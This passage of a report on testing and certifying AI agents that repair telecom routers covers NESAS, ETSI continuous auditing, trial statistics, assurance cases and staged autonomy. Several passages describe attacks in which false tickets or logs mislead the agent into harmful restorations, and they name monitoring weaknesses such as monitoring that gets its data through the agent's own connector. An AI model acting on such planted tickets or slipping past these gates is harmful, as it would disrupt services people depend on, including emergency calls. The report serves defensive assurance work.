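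Even the specification for NWDAF, the core network's analytics component, is about security functions. It doesn't measure how often the component's predictions are right or what happens after a compromised base station sends false counters.

| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test AI behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| NESAS audit | The supplier's development process | No |
| NESAS product evaluation | Equipment, using 3GPP's security tests | No |
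| Planned EU 5G scheme | 5G equipment and related components, building on existing industry schemes | No such test in the schemes it builds on |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | No, it assesses the organisation |

NESAS produces audit and test reports, and Germany's cybersecurity agency issues certificates based on the scheme. In 2021, the European Commission asked ENISA to prepare an EU-wide 5G certification scheme, but that scheme was still unfinished when the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026.

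That proposal would also change the framework for EU certification schemes. *Connect Europe & GSMA Europe's views on the Revised Cybersecurity Act* asks for changes to the framework and for the deletion of a section on supply chains. The two groups objected to what they called a "rip and replace" exercise, which would force operators to remove equipment from certain suppliers. That dispute is about who makes the equipment, and even a trusted supplier's agent could disconnect the wrong base stations.

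An operator can reasonably ask for a NESAS report when it buys a router or a core function, but it would need separate tests for the language model.

### How do the UK and US approaches compare?

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk category. Instead, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify and reduce security risks across their networks. Its definition of a security compromise includes anything that harms a network's availability or performance. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine an operator up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover.

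Regulations from 2022 add duties covering access, monitoring, suppliers, testing and recovery. Operators must give special protection to tools that monitor or analyse a network, and consider the risks of keeping those tools abroad. This could affect an operator that sends its telemetry to a model in a foreign data centre. A government code of practice explains what larger operators should do, but neither the Act nor the regulations set a pass mark for AI agents.

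In December 2025, the US agency CISA and its partners, including agencies from Australia, the UK and Germany, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power stations. The guidance is voluntary, and telecom networks aren't typical operational technology. But the main danger is similar, because a wrong command can stop a service people depend on.

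The agencies advise owners to ask first whether they need AI for the task. They recommend testing it before use, keeping people responsible for decisions and planning for its failure. They also warn against using language models to make safety decisions. They favour designs that send data out of the control system without giving the AI a permanent way back in. A read-only telecom assistant could work this way by receiving copies of alarms and logs on a separate server, but the router agent could not, because it needs access to the network to make a repair.

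## What evidence would show that a system is ready for live use?

An operator can gather convincing evidence that an agent is ready for one narrow job, such as restoring a router's last working configuration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes go wrong, the operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even those trials wouldn't show how the agent copes with an attacker who keeps rewriting a ticket until it fools the agent, and much of the evidence no longer applies once the supplier updates the model.

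### Is there an official test?

ETSI has been writing TS 104 216, a specification that would tell assessors how to check a system against EN 304 223, its standard for securing AI. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a post by the British trade association techUK, described the specification as still in development. ETSI doesn't appear to have published it since, but an operator should check ETSI's catalogue before planning an assessment.

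Without a common test method, two assessors could try different attacks on the same agent and reach different verdicts. TS 104 216 may specify what evidence an assessor has to see. It probably won't limit how often an agent may be wrong, because EN 304 223 sets no such limit.

ETSI's reports on testing are more general. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists one, TR 104 066, as *Security Testing of AI*. Another, TR 103 910, covers machine learning in critical systems. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report provides metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, and describes risk-based testing, which concentrates tests on the most serious risks. For the router agent, that would mean many more trials on routers that carry emergency calls than on the rest.

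Work specific to agents has only begun. In December 2025 a study group of the ITU, the UN's telecom agency, told ETSI and other standards bodies about a new project to write a technical report on evaluating the security of AI agents.

### What do failure-free trials prove?

Suppose an agent makes a harmful change in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

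$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The policy gate let through no unsafe actions in 240 trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.2 per cent. The Wilson interval, a common two-sided method, gives about 1.6 per cent. So the gate could still let through up to one unsafe action in every 60 to 80 attacks of the kind tested.

The table shows how many trials an operator needs for stricter claims. The last column assumes that 20 suitable faults occur each day.

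| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time to collect the failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 90 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | 15 days |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 4 years |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 changes has a tenth of the 0.1 per cent target failure rate, but only a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 4,700 trials raises its chance of passing to 92 per cent. The operator has to choose the rule before testing starts, because if it can restart the count after each failure, even a poor agent will eventually pass.

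The formula also assumes independent trials. The 240 trials of the gate consisted of 80 attacks, each run on three models. If the three models always gave the same result, there were really only 80 trials, and the upper bound rises to 3.7 per cent. For $n$ trials in groups of $m$ similar ones, a rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If an operator runs 300 tickets ten times each and $\rho$ is 0.5, its 3,000 trials are worth about 545. The upper bound is then 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1.

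No formula corrects for trials that don't resemble the real work, as Rogers found in the sixth phase of its upgrade.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. If only harmful changes count, an agent that never proposes anything gets a perfect score. The test therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of real faults for which the agent proposes a correct repair.

### Why these figures don't limit an attacker

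The failure rate in a trial estimates how often the agent fails on cases like those tested, but an attacker doesn't pick cases at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible wordings of a false ticket leads to a harmful change. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. But an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and may succeed every time.

In the cloud study, for example, well-known injection phrases failed where false explanations nearly always worked. More trials with the injection phrases would have lowered the upper bound without making the agent any safer.

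Several methods of security testing come closer to what an attacker would do:

- **Mutation.** Software takes an attack that nearly worked and makes many small changes to it, such as a different device name or log format.
- **Paired tests.** The agent receives the same fault twice, once with an irrelevant sentence added by a customer. If it proposes a different repair the second time, the sentence may have influenced it, though the testers need repeated runs to rule out random variation.
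- **Adaptive attack.** Skilled people see how the agent responds, revise their tickets and try again. They should know how the defences work, because a real attacker may find out.

A useful report of an adaptive attack describes the effort behind it. For example, it might state that three testers who could see the agent's responses worked for 40 hours and caused no harmful change. This gives the operator some idea of how much effort an attack would take, but it isn't a failure rate. The formula above doesn't give a valid upper bound from the testers' attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

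Ordinary software is easier to test thoroughly than a model. The gate described earlier makes seven checks that can each pass or fail, so there are $2^7=128$ combinations. An operator can test them all to confirm that the gate runs a change only when every check passes. These tests cover the decision rule completely, whatever the attacker writes, but they wouldn't find a flaw in how the gate reads its records.

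### Why a certificate goes out of date

A test result applies to one combination of model, standing instructions, tools, documents and permissions. In the gate study, the same safety prompt worked far better with one model than with another. New instructions or a revised manual in the retrieval store can also change what the agent does, even if the model stays the same.

In announcing a new specification, ETSI (2026) called traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a way to repeat most of an audit automatically. It requires a new assessment whenever an organisation deploys a new model. Between deployments, assessments run on a schedule or after a warning sign, such as drifting data or a security anomaly.

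An operator should add its own triggers for a new assessment. One is a model update by the supplier, which may happen without the operator deploying anything if the supplier hosts the model. Others are changes to the standing instructions, a connector or the agent's permissions.

### How continuous auditing works

ETSI divides the process into six steps, numbered A0 to A5. For the router agent, they might look like this:

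1. **Scoping (A0).** The operator lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the agent. If they conflict, the law comes first, followed by harmonised standards and then by industry practice and company policy.
2. **Turning requirements into measurements (A1).** The operator starts with a broad quality such as robustness and names a risk, for example that a false ticket leads to a wrong restoration. It then writes a requirement, a metric with a threshold, and a method of measurement. Here, the metric could be the share of restorations that break a working route, measured on an emulated network.
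3. **Collecting evidence (A2).** Software gathers logs, configuration files, model versions and test results.
4. **Judging it (A3).** Software compares each result with its threshold and flags any that fall short.
5. **Reporting (A4).** A report gives the system's status, with links from each result to the evidence and the original requirement.
6. **Following up (A5).** The operator corrects any failure, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

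A1 requires most of the judgement. The operator has to justify each threshold, state how often it will measure, and identify sources of uncertainty, including random variation in the model's answers. If the testing tool itself contains AI, such as a language model that grades repairs, the operator also has to account for its errors. Stakeholders approve the plan before the first assessment and again after significant changes.

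ETSI offers three ways to reach a verdict from the report. The operator can carry out its own assessment, give the report and evidence to an outside assessor, or seek certification. A certification body could also connect its own software to the evidence and maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or withdraws as new results arrive. The operator is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying its rules correctly.

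In all three routes the operator leads step A1, so it proposes the measurements that others will use to judge it. An operator that measured only whether routers accept the agent's commands could report excellent results while the agent restored the wrong address ranges. An outside assessor should therefore examine the plan before any results.

With continuous auditing, an operator's system could also query the model supplier's assessment results and include them in its own report, which ETSI calls a "chain of assurance". This would save work, but the supplier would have tested its model without the operator's tickets and tools.

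### Two examples and their gaps

One of ETSI's examples resembles a telecom assistant. A company uses an AI to summarise support tickets and draft replies, and wants to keep personal data out of the AI's outputs and logs. The company sets a limit of 0.5 per cent of entries and scans for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week and after each deployment. The scan finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of entries, so the system passes.

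The strength of that pass depends on the number of entries scanned, which the example report doesn't give. If the company found 3 leaks in 1,000 entries, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.8 per cent, which is above the limit. With 30 leaks in 10,000 entries, the bound is about 0.4 per cent and the pass is convincing. The result also depends on the scanner's accuracy. If it catches only half of all leaks, the true rate is 0.6 per cent and the system should have failed.

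The other example is about drift. A forecasting model's input data changes, and the company measures the change with the Population Stability Index:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a category's share of the training data and $q_i$ is its share of recent data. Suppose radio, transport and core faults made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an operator's training tickets but now make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The index is then 0.24, above the 0.20 limit in ETSI's example.

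In the example, the index reaches 0.27, the system temporarily loses its conforming status, and the company plans to retrain the model on recent data. If false tickets had caused the change, retraining would make the problem worse, so someone has to find out why the data changed before acting on the audit.

*Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, by Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped develop the method, describes ETSI's specification as the first for tracking legal requirements for AI continuously and automatically. But both examples in the specification are about invented companies, and it reports no trial on a working system, so it doesn't show how many failures the method catches or what it costs to run. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, though it expects future harmonised standards to.

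### An illustrative assurance case

An assurance case connects test results to a decision about live use, because the results alone don't show that an agent is ready. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

In this illustrative case, an agent reads tickets and telemetry and proposes router changes. No operator has published these results. The top claim is that the agent can restore one transport router at a time to the latest configuration that ran for a week without a fault, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 restorations will leave service worse for more than five minutes. The claim applies only to the tested versions of the model, instructions, tools and documents.

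| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises when a restoration is the right repair | Trials on past faults, including tickets about healthy equipment | The past faults were easier, or the tickets revealed the answer |
| It can't make any other change | Attempts at forbidden changes, and all combinations of the gate's checks | A password in an old ticket gives it another way in |
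| False tickets and logs don't lead to harmful restorations | An adaptive attack by outside testers | The testers ran out of time, or didn't know the defences |
| The router undoes a bad restoration within five minutes | Timed rehearsals, some with the management connection cut | The monitoring misses failed emergency calls |
| The operator notices when any of this stops being true | Deliberate faults in the monitoring, and unannounced version changes | The monitoring gets its data through the agent's own connector |

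The operator has to answer each defeater. For the second sub-claim, it could search old tickets for passwords, change any it finds, and check that routers accept changes only through the gate. If it can't answer a defeater, it should narrow the top claim. For instance, an operator that can't monitor emergency calls could exclude the routers that carry them from the claim.

It is tempting to multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose the agent chooses a wrong restoration in 2 per cent of cases, the gate misses one in ten of these, and rollback fails for one in twenty of those that remain. The rate of lasting harm would be

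$$0.02\times 0.1\times 0.05=0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. But the 1 in 10 may have come from tests with random errors. If an outdated network map misleads both the agent and the gate, the gate could miss all the resulting mistakes, and the rate would rise to as much as 1 in 1,000. The assurance case should list every record and connection that two safeguards share.

TM Forum's work on trust is most relevant to the second sub-claim. An operator could test whether it can reconstruct its agent's decisions, as Guy Lupo recommends, by choosing 59 past actions at random and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct each one from the records. If all 59 succeed, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such actions can be reconstructed.

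TM Forum's governance certification could support the second and fifth sub-claims, but not the first.

### From replay to limited autonomy

The operator can collect the evidence in four stages and give the agent more authority only after each one. The thresholds below are illustrative too. A draft is "harmful" if applying it would have made service worse.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions for entry | Conditions for withdrawal |
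|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Read copies of past tickets and telemetry | A written claim, fixed versions, and test cases kept out of training | Test answers turn up in the training data |
| Read-only use | Read live data and draft changes that nobody applies | No harmful draft in 598 replayed cases, and a correct repair for at least half of the real faults | A leak of customer or network data, or more than 1% harmful drafts in a month |
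| Approved changes | Make a change after an engineer approves it and the gate checks it | No harmful draft in 598 live cases, and engineers reject all 59 planted bad drafts | A change without a valid approval, or engineers miss more than 1 in 20 planted drafts |
| Limited autonomy | Restore one router at a time without approval | 2,995 trials without lasting harm, 299 successful rollbacks, and an outside attack test that caused no harmful change | Three wrong restorations in 30 days, or any that blocks emergency calls, exceeds the agent's permissions or fails to roll back |

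If the agent proposes a different repair from the one the engineers made, replaying old records can't show whether it would have worked. The operator has to recreate the fault on an emulated network and apply the agent's repair there. The operator should also remove everything engineers added to the ticket after they found the cause.

During read-only use, engineers should make their own diagnosis before they see the agent's draft, or the comparison will show only that they agreed with it. At the approval stage, the operator should count all harmful drafts, including those that engineers rejected. Otherwise it will credit the agent with the engineers' corrections when deciding whether to let the agent act without their approval.

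The agent loses its autonomy after three wrong restorations in a month rather than one, because the claim allows for occasional failures. With 600 restorations a month and a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more failures in a month is about 2 per cent. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, the chance is about 94 per cent. The limit would therefore rarely stop an acceptable agent and would usually catch one that had become ten times worse, though perhaps only after several weeks. A single failure is enough to withdraw autonomy if it could lead to deaths or breach the agent's permissions.

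After a withdrawal, the agent returns to read-only use until the operator has found the cause. Staff should be able to remove the agent's write permission directly on the routers, without relying on the agent or its connector. After a model update, the agent returns to offline replay.

This last rule is hard to follow because collecting 2,995 live cases at 20 faults a day takes five months, and suppliers often release a new model sooner than that. The operator can keep the old version for longer if its contract allows, and run most trials on an emulated network, where thousands of trials may take days. It can also base more of the case for readiness on tests of the gate, the permissions and the rollback. These don't change with the model, so the results stay valid longer.

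### Should an outsider judge the evidence?

An outside assessor might try attacks that the operator's own engineers hadn't thought of, and could inspect evidence that callers never see.

A full outside assessment after every update could cost a small operator more than it saves by using the agent, but much of the work doesn't need an outsider each time. An assessor could examine the plan, the gate and the rollback once, and the operator's software could then repeat the routine tests and send the results. The assessor would return for major changes and for new attack tests. Operators that buy the same agent could share the cost of testing it, but each would still need to test its own permissions and network.

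An assessor needs people who understand language models, router configuration and attacks on both, but such people are scarce. Without them, an assessor may do little more than check that documents exist. Until more are available, it makes sense to use them to assess systems whose mistakes could block emergency calls, and to let operators assess read-only assistants themselves.

Operators also have good reason to protect their network data. A map of the routers and their weaknesses would help an attacker, and tickets contain customers' details. The assessor could work on the operator's premises, use an emulated network with changed names and addresses, and leave with only the results. ETSI's method similarly lets an operator mark items as confidential and share evidence through a secure interface.

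An assessor who sees only the records the operator's software sends can't tell whether failures have been left out. Access to the original logs for a random sample of days would help. The assessor could also write test tickets and keep them secret until the test begins. These tickets require no customer data, and keeping them secret prevents the operator from tuning the agent to pass.

The case for an outside assessor is strongest at the final stage, when the agent starts changing routers without approval. Until then, an engineer can still reject a bad change, and the operator can correct a weak test before anyone loses service.
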